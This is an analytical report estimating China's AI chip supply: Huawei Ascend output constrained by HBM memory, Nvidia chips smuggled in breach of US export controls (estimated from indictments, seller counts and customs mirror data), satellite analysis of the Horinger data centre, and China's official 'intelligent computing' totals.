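| Left for 2026 | 166.4 − 24.0 − 97.6 | 44.8 million GB |
| 910Cs it could supply in 2026 | 44.8 million × 80% ÷ 128 GB | 280,000 |

The memory stockpile was fixed, so some errors in the estimates only move chips from one year to another. If Huawei made 100,000 fewer 910Cs in 2025 than Epoch AI estimates, it had enough memory left to make 100,000 more in 2026.

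Epoch AI also estimates the supply of smuggled memory from the revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung products that have allegedly sent restricted memory to China. It counts their revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled memory, divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and again assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei. By this method, using smuggled memory in 2025 left enough in the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs in 2026, bringing that year's total to 430,000. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative.

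Sources disagree about whether the trade continues. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that the CoAsia and Faraday channel had closed, because the companies' revenue had returned to normal. By June 2026, Wang and colleagues thought that some Chinese companies were still getting HBM3, a newer generation of the memory, through other countries. Some of it reportedly arrived in partly assembled modules, and the buyers then moved it onto Chinese chips.

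### CXMT's planned increase

Once the stockpile is gone, CXMT will be Huawei's main legal source of HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate how much of CXMT's capacity goes to HBM.

| End of year | HBM wafers per month | CXMT's total wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 |

CXMT has a strong commercial reason to expand HBM production more slowly. Wang and colleagues calculate that ordinary memory earns much higher margins than CXMT's HBM and provides more than three times as many bits per wafer. The company's share prospectus does not mention HBM. The forecast therefore assumes that the Chinese government will push CXMT to make more of it.

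CXMT also has technical trouble supplying eight-layer HBM3 reliably, and twelve-layer stacks are harder. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts the company three to four years behind the global leaders.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI combines these sources with Huawei's product plans to estimate 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The last column below uses the usual conversion factors.

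| Chip | Likely source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile and smuggling | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1.5 million** | **880,000** |

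Only 14% of this computing power comes from chips with Chinese HBM. Half of the units are 950PRs, which have slower memory. The evidence that this memory is not HBM is indirect. An apparent photograph of the 950PR shows memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM, and Epoch AI infers that they resemble LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei designed the 950's memory itself but has disclosed little about its production.

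Epoch AI notes that its total closely matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This is a weaker check than it looks, because only half of the total comes from the memory calculation. The other half, the 750,000 950PRs, also comes from press reports of Huawei's plans.

The 950PR target may be too high for 2026. Epoch AI puts the start of mass production in the first quarter, but in late March RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, cited insiders who expected it to begin in April. A delay of a few months could push many of the chips into 2027.

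Other news suggests that supply is tight. According to The Straits Times, Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing a component shortage. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data centre, which is half of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole year. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that it could not keep up with demand.

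### How much the guesses matter

The table changes one input at a time in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate and leaves everything else the same.

| Input | Original assumption | Alternative | Change in total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of Chinese HBM | Year-end wafer rates and a five-month lag | Full-year wafer rates and no lag | +364,000 |
| Smuggled memory, 2025 and 2026 | Enough for 230,000 chips | None | −159,000 |
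| Number of 950PRs | 750,000 | 500,000 | −126,000 |
| Huawei's part of the stockpile | 80% | 70% or 90% | ∓103,000 |
| Packaging yield for stockpiled memory | 80% | 70% or 90% | ∓103,000 |
| CXMT's overall HBM yield | about 25% | 35% | +49,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 65% | −14,000 |

Timing changes the estimate most and is also the easiest input to get wrong. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to reach 30,000 HBM wafers a month only at the end of 2026. An analyst who applied that rate to the whole year and ignored the lag would overestimate Huawei's output from Chinese HBM fourfold. The original assumption is much more realistic than the alternative, so this row mostly shows how large that error would be.

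The guesses about smuggling, the stockpile and packaging are less certain. If Huawei got 70% of the stockpile and no smuggled memory, its total would be about 620,000 H100e. SMIC's yield is not in the table because it does not affect output while memory is the scarcer part. For the same reason, news of better yields at SMIC does not by itself justify a higher forecast.

### Other forecasts for 2026 and 2027

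Forecasts from late 2025 vary widely. The table converts them to H100e in the same way.

| Source | Chips in 2026 | H100e in 2026 | Chips in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 | 200,000–240,000 | |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | 650,000 | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 1.3 million | 4 million |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 | |

The lowest forecast, by Patel and colleagues, nearly matches the 240,000 chips that Epoch AI expects to be made with Chinese HBM. Patel and colleagues assumed that foreign memory would run out by the end of 2025 and that Huawei would then depend on CXMT. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, so they did not anticipate 750,000 of the 950PR chips that use it.

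McGuire based his median case on the higher public estimates and doubled it for the high case, which he considered very aggressive. He credited SemiAnalysis with a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but its forecast in that range was for 2026. It had forecast 805,000 for 2025, so McGuire's high case for that year, 800,000 chips, nearly matched SemiAnalysis's existing forecast. The US Commerce Department's figure for 2025, 200,000, was half of his median.

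Reports of Huawei's plans can be misread because they sometimes count dies instead of chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg story from September 2025, gave a target of 1.6 million dies for 2026, including 100,000 chips with four dies each. If the other chips had two dies each, the target was about 700,000 chips, less than half of the later figure of 1.5 million. Huawei may have raised its plans after designing the 950PR around memory that was easier to get.

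### Projections for 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI projects just under 1 million H100e from Chinese HBM alone in 2028. It assumes that CXMT meets the schedule above, that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls to 65% as other Chinese designers compete for it, and that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells it all to Huawei.

This is only slightly more than Huawei's total for 2026, but the 2026 total includes chips with foreign HBM or no HBM. Output of chips with Chinese HBM alone would rise about eightfold, from 121,000 H100e. Another 750,000 chips like the 950PR would add 379,000 H100e in 2028, although Epoch AI sees no sign of such chips in Huawei's roadmap.

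On the same basis, Nvidia's lead in output would shrink from about 200-fold in 2026 to 100-fold in 2028. Epoch AI splits each gap into two factors. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, it has 11 times as much memory and gets nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. More memory will therefore help Huawei less than it would today unless its chips also improve.

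Huawei has since brought forward its next chip. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips as it targets Nvidia* (2026) reports that the Ascend 960DT will launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. While memory remains scarce, an earlier launch raises total output only if the new chip provides more computing power per gigabyte of memory. If the chip has twice the speed but also twice the memory, Huawei can make only half as many, and total output stays the same.

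The projection for 2030 is much rougher. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies will start 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei will make only the Ascend 980, whose specifications are still unknown, and that the chip will have 384 GB of memory and eight times the 950's 4-bit speed. The result is 12 to 18 million H100e.

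Epoch AI describes the wafer figure as optimistic. Some analysts expect 1.4 million a month, which would reduce the result to between 8 and 13 million H100e if nothing else changed. The projection also assumes a chip with twice as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as the 96 GB version of the 950DT. Without that improvement, the projection would fall by half.

Logic production could also limit output by then. At the 13 H100e per wafer in the first example, Huawei would need about 6,500 wafers a month for its projected output in 2028 but 80,000 to 120,000 for the 2030 projection. Better yields and denser circuits would reduce the 2030 requirement. Even so, Huawei might need most of the 100,000 advanced wafers a month that China reportedly hopes to reach by 2028. To supply everyone else, China would have to come much closer to its target of another 500,000 by 2030.

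## Estimating smuggled chips from court cases, market reports and trade records

Smuggled chips are foreign chips that someone has moved into China in breach of US export controls. Nearly all of the known ones are Nvidia designs, so each adds to China's total but nothing to the domestic part. A higher estimate of smuggling therefore means a lower domestic share. (Smuggled memory in Huawei's chips has no such effect, because those chips already count as domestic.)

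Nobody publishes a count of smuggled chips, so analysts work from criminal cases, journalists' interviews with sellers, and mismatches in trade statistics. The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), which gives a median of 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines separate estimates of diversion, where chips leave legitimate supply chains outside China, and of resale inside China. In principle every smuggled chip goes through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

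### Scaling up the known cases

For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI listed twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that it knew had failed.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| **Total** | **157,000** | **282,000** |

Two cases make up almost 90% of the computing power, and the number of chips that reached China is uncertain in both. US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a company that was sending it on to China. In the indictment, they explicitly place only $510 million of servers in China, or about 29,000 H100e at the same price per unit of computing power. They also allege that most of the company's other orders went there. Epoch AI's model uses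 a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The 50,000 in the table is the difference. Those chips could be in China, in a data centre that Nvidia did not visit, or in storage, so Epoch AI lets the number smuggled vary from zero to 50,000.

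The model then allows for cases that nobody has found:

Smuggled total = alleged amount × fraction that really reached China ÷ fraction of smuggling detected

Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate is about 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. There is no direct evidence for AI chips, so Epoch AI based its estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It assumes a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments.

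The table shows how much the estimate depends on this input. The first row counts every allegation in full. The second uses the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for Supermicro and Megaspeed, then applies Epoch's median assumption that 80% of what is alleged is accurate.

| Known smuggling (H100e) | 10% detected | 25% detected | 80% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 282,000 | 2.8 million | 1.1 million | 350,000 |
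| 153,000 | 1.5 million | 610,000 | 190,000 |

The second row is close to Epoch AI's own estimate for diversion, which has a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about the detection rate.

The detection rate applies to computing power, not to the number of smugglers. If investigators find large schemes more easily than small ones, they could miss most smugglers and still detect well over 25% of the chips. A fixed rate also exaggerates the effect of each discovery. At 25%, a new indictment covering 10,000 H100e adds 40,000 H100e to the estimate, even though the discovery is evidence that investigators are catching a larger share.

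### Counting sellers in China

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. This method comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.

The number of sellers comes from press investigations. In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and interviewed 11. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

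For 2024, Epoch AI uses a 90% interval of 38 to 150 for the number of sellers. It widens this to 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer reports gave numbers. The range for sales per seller is 204 to 12,000 chips a year.

With a range that wide, a few large sellers affect the total more than all the small ones. If sales follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities with a few very high values, the median seller handles about 1,600 chips a year, but the average is about 2,700. For 75 sellers, multiplying by the median gives 120,000 chips a year, while multiplying by the average gives about 200,000. The Financial Times reported that one seller, Gate of the Era, moved almost $400 million worth of chips in about three months of 2025, while the US ban on Nvidia's H20 was in force. Epoch AI raised its upper limit for that period to account for sellers of this size.

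Some buyers arrange their own imports and never appear in this market. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through sellers and scales up the result to cover the rest. The estimate could also be too high, since two brokers who handle the same chips might both report them as sales. The final resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

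### Combining the two estimates

Epoch AI combines the diversion and resale estimates by repeatedly drawing a value from each and averaging the two. It gives the diversion estimate more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. Yet the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure of 700,000 than to the diversion figure of 530,000.

This happens because both distributions have a long tail of high values. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to be 300,000, 600,000 or 1.2 million, giving a median of 600,000. Taking one draw from each gives nine equally likely pairs. The median of their averages is 750,000, because a high draw raises the average by more than a low draw lowers it. Extreme results also become less common, since only one pair in nine has two draws of 1.2 million, which is why Epoch AI's combined interval is narrower than either of the originals.

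Averaging the logarithms of the draws would avoid the upward shift. With equal weights and roughly lognormal estimates, the combined median would be about 610,000, which is 50,000 lower, a small difference compared with the interval. The width of the interval is a bigger concern. It should narrow this much only if the two estimates have independent errors, but five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in Epoch AI's resale evidence, and some of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale may have come from the alleged Supermicro scheme.

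### Comparison with CNAS and ChinaTalk

CNAS estimated smuggling for 2024, and ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025. Epoch AI's figures are higher for both years, but the gap is much smaller in number of chips than in computing power.

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2024 (CNAS)** | | | |
| Chips | 136,000 | 169,000 | +24% |
| H100e | 103,000 | 159,000 | +54% |
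| H100e per chip | 0.76 | 0.94 | +24% |
| **2025 (ChinaTalk)** | | | |
| Chips | 216,000 | 280,000 | +30% |
| H100e | 312,000 | 480,000 | +54% |
| H100e per chip | 1.44 | 1.71 | +19% |

Different assumptions about the mix of chips explain about half of the gap between estimates of smuggled computing power for 2024 and two-fifths for 2025. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 83% of the chips were Hoppers (H100s and H200s) and CNAS assumes about 67%, with older A100s making up the rest. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that roughly half were Blackwells, at about 2.5 H100e each. ChinaTalk's average of 1.44 H100e per chip implies that about 30% were Blackwells, if the others were Hoppers.

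Epoch AI has good reasons for the higher proportion of Blackwells. The Financial Times described the B200 as the most widely available smuggled chip in mid-2025, the Supermicro indictment mentions B200s, and Megaspeed's missing chips seem to be mostly Blackwells.

ChinaTalk's cumulative total of 452,000 H100e counts each of the 140,000 chips that CNAS estimated were smuggled in 2024 as one H100e, although on CNAS's assumptions about a third of them were less powerful A100s. Using 103,000 H100e for that year would reduce the total to about 415,000.

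New evidence can change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro allegations became public. The rough agreement among the three estimates is weaker support than it appears, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both drew on CNAS.

All three count chips that entered China, whether or not they still work. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

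### Mirror trade data

Customs records provide evidence independent of sellers and prosecutors. The exporting and importing countries each record a legal shipment, and economists call the comparison of the two records mirror data. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

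Two of the smaller cases on Epoch AI's list work out at $25,000 per H100, and the Supermicro case at about $18,000 per H100e. At those prices, the missing $3.2 billion would buy 130,000 to 180,000 H100e, or 20% to 27% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. It would represent fewer chips if importers declared the resale price, which can be up to twice as high.

But some of the gap may have causes other than smuggling. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values usually leave out, though this could explain only a small part of a sixfold difference. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January and so be counted in different years. The product code for servers also covers ordinary machines that can legally be sold to China.

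A more important difference is how countries record origin and destination. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, explains that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. A server made in Taiwan and sent through Malaysia therefore appears in Chinese records as Taiwanese. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China.

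This rule could make the Malaysian figure too high or too low. If an ordinary server made in Malaysia were sold legally through Hong Kong, China could record it as an import from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded it as an export to Hong Kong. A smuggled server made in Taiwan might not appear in the Malaysian gap, even if it passed through Malaysia.

Prices help to separate AI servers from ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues divided the value of servers from Malaysia and Indonesia by their number and got an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of a server with eight of Nvidia's best chips. The average rose sharply in 2026 and is now higher than for servers sent to the United States. Most of the machines may not have been AI servers, since one $4 million rack and nine $10,000 servers also average about $400,000, but AI hardware makes up most of the value either way.

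Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If all of that money were spent on eight-chip B200 servers at $400,000 each, it would buy 220,000 chips, or about 500,000 H100e. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025.

### Assigning chips to countries

Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer also uses customs records, chiefly of chips leaving Taiwan, to estimate how many each country has received. These records usually do not identify the chip inside a server, so any count based on them has to convert shipment values into chips using assumptions about prices and the share of servers that are for AI. The stated destination may also not be the final one. If someone moves a server from Malaysia to China without an accurate export record, a count based on the first shipment will still place it in Malaysia. Chinese import records can correct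 this only when the importer declares the server properly.

Searching for individual shipments avoids the price assumptions but finds very little. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, or 0.4% of the Malaysian gap. The group also found 56 restricted chips in six months of purchasing records from Chinese universities and research institutes. It thinks both numbers almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in the documents.

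### Evidence from late 2026

For years Nvidia played down smuggling. *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that in October 2026 the company called it "a drop in the bucket". Whether that is fair depends on the comparison, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about 3% of the world's AI computing power but a third of China's.

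Nvidia's position changed on 3 December, when Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee and told its chairman he believed smugglers were moving computers that contain Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as Huang's first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China.

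The testimony makes it very hard to defend an estimate of nearly zero smuggled chips, but it does little to narrow the range of estimates. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, notes that senators repeatedly asked how many chips Megaspeed had received but did not get a clear answer. In a written statement, Huang (2026) told the committee that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China and that Nvidia was still investigating.

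The highest recent estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), which says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, not counting the models Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converted this to as many as 1.5 million chips, at one kilowatt each. The number of chips depends on which models they are and whether the power figure includes the rest of the data centre. The table uses Nvidia's rated power per chip for the chips alone and assumes twice that for the whole data centre.

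| What the 1.5 GW covers | If all H100s | If all B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 2.1 million H100e | 3.4 million H100e |
| Chips and the rest of the data centre | 1.1 million H100e | 1.7 million H100e |

Even the lowest result is well above Epoch AI's median, although it falls inside the 90% interval. Timing explains part of the difference, since SemiAnalysis published its figure in November 2026 and Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis bases its figure on its own model of chip production and destinations, which it sells to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check the figure.

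*64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China* (Morales, 2026) reports on new indictments in Taiwan. The authorities intercepted 56 of the 64 servers. Morales also writes that smugglers got 74 units into China, apparently including other shipments, and values each at $4 million to $5 million, about ten times the usual price of an eight-chip server. The 74 units come to about 1,300 H100e if they are eight-chip servers, or about 13,000 if they are 72-chip racks, which would fit the price better.

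Malaysia has also seized AI chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that officers found 72 server units in June and gives their value in Singapore dollars. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that they stopped another shipment in October. An estimate of the chips that reached China should exclude seized chips, and two seizures cannot show what fraction of smuggled chips gets through.

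### What would narrow the range

Among the known cases, finding out whether Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips went to China would narrow the diversion estimate most. In the calculation that assumes 25% detection, the estimate falls from 610,000 H100e to about 430,000 if none did and rises to about 790,000 if all did.

If Megaspeed's chips are found elsewhere in Asia, Chinese companies might still have just as much computing power, because they could be renting those chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Counting Megaspeed's chips as remotely used instead of smuggled would not change that total.

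Sales and location records could replace much of the guesswork about how much smuggling is detected. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to each data centre in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. Subtracting the chips still in place from those totals would give an upper limit on diversion from those sites. Nvidia says it has deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but Huang gave no results from it in his statement.

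Server makers can also use their records to trace individual machines. HWSW's *Jelent a Gigabyte* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte matched Nvidia servers found in Shanghai to a delivery to Malaysia in late 2025. Gigabyte did not name the buyer and could not explain how the servers had reached China.

Malaysia lacks the records to track such deliveries itself. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has asked the US for the names of companies importing the chips. The US rules issued in November require licences for exports to Malaysia and several other countries, so future shipments should at least create a record of declared buyers.

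Analysts could also test the detection rate by checking how often separate investigations find the same chips. The Financial Times found about 44,000 H100e on sale between April and July 2025, while the Supermicro indictment explicitly places about 29,000 in China in April and May. If all 29,000 were among the chips the newspaper found, prosecutors had traced about two-thirds of that sample, and a 25% detection rate would look too low. If there was no overlap, the true rate could be much lower than two-thirds. Serial numbers or sales contracts could show whether the two sets overlap, but neither the newspaper nor the prosecutors have published enough detail to match them.

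## Evidence from data centres, official capacity figures and AI use

Estimates of sales, production and smuggling count chips on their way to a user. Analysts can also look for data centres where chips are running, use the Chinese government's figures for installed capacity, or work out how many chips China's AI services need. This evidence rarely shows who designed the chips, so it is mostly useful for checking the country's total.

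### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, that the chips running at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia total 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That makes the campus one of the largest known AI data centres in China.

Cottier and Bye began with satellite images of the campus's three zones, which contain nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the North zone have little cooling equipment on their roofs, while those in the West and South zones have a lot. AI servers can use more than ten times as much power in the same space as average servers, and all of it turns into heat. They therefore left out the North zone and kept four finished buildings in the other two zones. From the type, size and number of the cooling units, they calculated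 that servers in the four buildings could use up to 286 megawatts (MW).

By August 2026, satellite images showed moving fans at three of the four buildings, a sign that they were running. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves coloured ghost images.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database entry for the site, assumes that the buildings are 76% full, which leaves 170 MW in the three that are running. No image shows which chips use that power, so Cottier and Bye assumed that each building contains the models Huawei was selling four months before that building opened. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.

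| Question | Evidence | Seen or assumed? |
|---|---|---|
| Which buildings hold AI chips? | Number of cooling units | Units seen; use inferred |
| How much power can they use? | Model of the cooling equipment | Calculated from what is visible |
| Which buildings are running? | Moving fans, water vapour, parked cars | Seen |
| How full are they? | Occupancy rate reported for the whole Horinger New Area | Assumed to apply to Huawei |
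| Which chips do they contain? | Huawei's sales four months earlier | Assumed |
| How fast are the chips? | Huawei's specifications | Rated speed, not measured |

The estimate depends heavily on the occupancy rate, which is for a whole district, and Huawei's buildings could be much fuller or emptier. The estimate would be about 107,000 H100e at 100% occupancy and about 53,000 at 50%.

The choice of chip affects the site's total nearly as much. Epoch AI expects a sixth building, due in 2028, to hold Ascend 950s, which by its figures need about 3.6 kilowatts per H100e. The 910Cs in the newest operating building need about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. If the newest operating building already held 950s, the site's total would fall to about 64,000 H100e.

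Epoch AI's figures for another campus in Inner Mongolia, also thought to use 910Cs, suggest a higher number for Horinger. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives that campus 123,000 H100e at 221 MW, or 1.8 kilowatts per H100e. At the same ratio, Horinger would have about 95,000. The evidence for the second site is weaker, though, because Epoch AI calls its naming of ByteDance as the owner speculative and assumed that each building opened three months after construction ended.

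Cottier and Bye consider their result plausible because it would take only about a ninth of the 907,000 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. The comparison shows that Huawei had enough chips to fill the buildings, but it does not independently confirm the sales figure, because they used the same sales data to decide which chips to expect. The study is better evidence that Huawei has built and switched on large sites than that it has shipped a particular number of chips.

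Power is an even rougher guide to AI computing in the country as a whole. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) found in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ 15-fold. Their own count is over 24 gigawatts. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, that would be enough for 11 million H100e, several times any count of China's chips. Most of the capacity must therefore serve ordinary computers or stand empty.

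### Epoch AI's Trainium2 error

Epoch AI has had to correct one estimate that relied largely on evidence from data centres. In January 2026 it put the total number of Amazon's Trainium2 AI chips at 2.5 million. The following month, Amazon disclosed that it had just over 1.4 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that it adopted Amazon's figure on 23 March.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the original reasoning. Satellite images and statements from Amazon suggested that two large sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about a million Trainium2s at the end of 2025. Both sites serve Anthropic, the AI developer. To get from there to a total for all Trainium2s, Epoch AI had to guess two more numbers:

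- the fraction of Anthropic's Trainium2s that were at these sites (70–85%)
- the fraction of all Trainium2s that Anthropic used (60–90%)

With these ranges, the published version of the model gives a median of 1.9 million chips and a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is just inside the interval.

If the two sites held a million chips, they had about 74% of all Trainium2s. The two guesses allow a share anywhere from 42% to 77%. Epoch AI may therefore have counted the chips at the sites fairly well and gone wrong when it scaled up to the total. Amazon did not publish a year-end count for each site, so the sites may also have held fewer chips than Epoch AI thought.

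The excess of 1.1 million chips equals about 730,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire output in 2025. A similar mistake would be easier to make in China. The two American sites held most of the Trainium2s in existence, but Horinger has only about 4% of China's computing power, if the national total is around 2 million H100e, so scaling up from Horinger would multiply any error by about 25. The mistake would also be harder to discover, because Huawei publishes no shipment figures that could be used to correct the result.

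### The official "intelligent computing" total

The Chinese government publishes a national figure for "intelligent computing power", the combined peak speed of the country's AI hardware. *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026), a Xinhua news agency report, gives the National Data Administration's total for the end of 2025 as 1.59 million PFLOP/s at FP16. Dividing by the H100's 16-bit speed of 0.989 PFLOP/s gives about 1.6 million H100e.

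Many accounts of the figure leave out the number format. One is CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), an English article republished by a Chinese trade-promotion body. A reader who assumed the total was for 8-bit arithmetic would divide by 1.979 and get 800,000 H100e. The agency specifies 16 bits, so the higher result is correct.

Other official figures use the same format, so they can be converted in the same way.

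| Date | Intelligent computing power (PFLOP/s at FP16) | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788,000 | 800,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,590,000 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882,000 | 1.90 million |
| July 2026 | 2,450,000 | 2.48 million |

The first figure appears in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025), a report by CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) quotes a vice-minister for the March figure, and the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) confirms that it refers to FP16 capacity. The July figure has much weaker support because it comes from a brief news summary, *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*.

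Older totals are harder to compare. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives 280,000 PFLOP/s for the end of 2024, but this is for 32-bit arithmetic and covers all kinds of computing, including ordinary servers. Hanso's *More than Meets the AI* (2025) reports that the government's target for 2025 also used 32-bit arithmetic. Putting the 2024 figure into the table would make China's AI computing power appear to have grown almost sixfold in a year.

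### What the official total counts

Even with the right format, the official total may not cover the same chips as Epoch AI's or ChinaTalk's estimates. One reason for doubt is how fast it has grown. By the official figures, China added about 810,000 H100e in the second half of 2025, while Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei, Cambricon and smuggled chips come to slightly over a million for the whole year. The official total rose by another 870,000 H100e in the first seven months of 2026, about as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in the full year.

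Some of this growth could come from chips that buyers received earlier and installed later. Officials might also have found more existing data centres to count, or included the cheaper Nvidia cards that Epoch AI leaves out. The total also depends on whether operators reported dense or sparse speeds, because using the sparse rating would double an Nvidia chip's counted capacity.

The government's monitoring system covers only part of the total. *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (高, 2025) reported that in late December 2025, officials could monitor 857,000 PFLOP/s and assign work to 96,000. The monitored part was just over half of the total for the end of the year. By March 2026, the system had connected 1.37 million PFLOP/s, or 73%. CGTN's report does not explain how officials measured the rest. Companies with smuggled chips have a reason to hide them from such a system or describe them as something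 else.

China Daily reports that a cluster of data centres in Hohhot and Ulanqab, two cities in Inner Mongolia, had 273,000 PFLOP/s of intelligent computing power in May 2026, or about 276,000 H100e if the figure uses the national format. Epoch AI's estimates for two sites in the cluster that month were 41,000 H100e at Horinger and 123,000 at the VNET site, together 59% of the official figure. Other data centres in the two cities could easily supply the remainder, so the figures are compatible. This is only a rough check, because they would also be compatible if either were off by a third.

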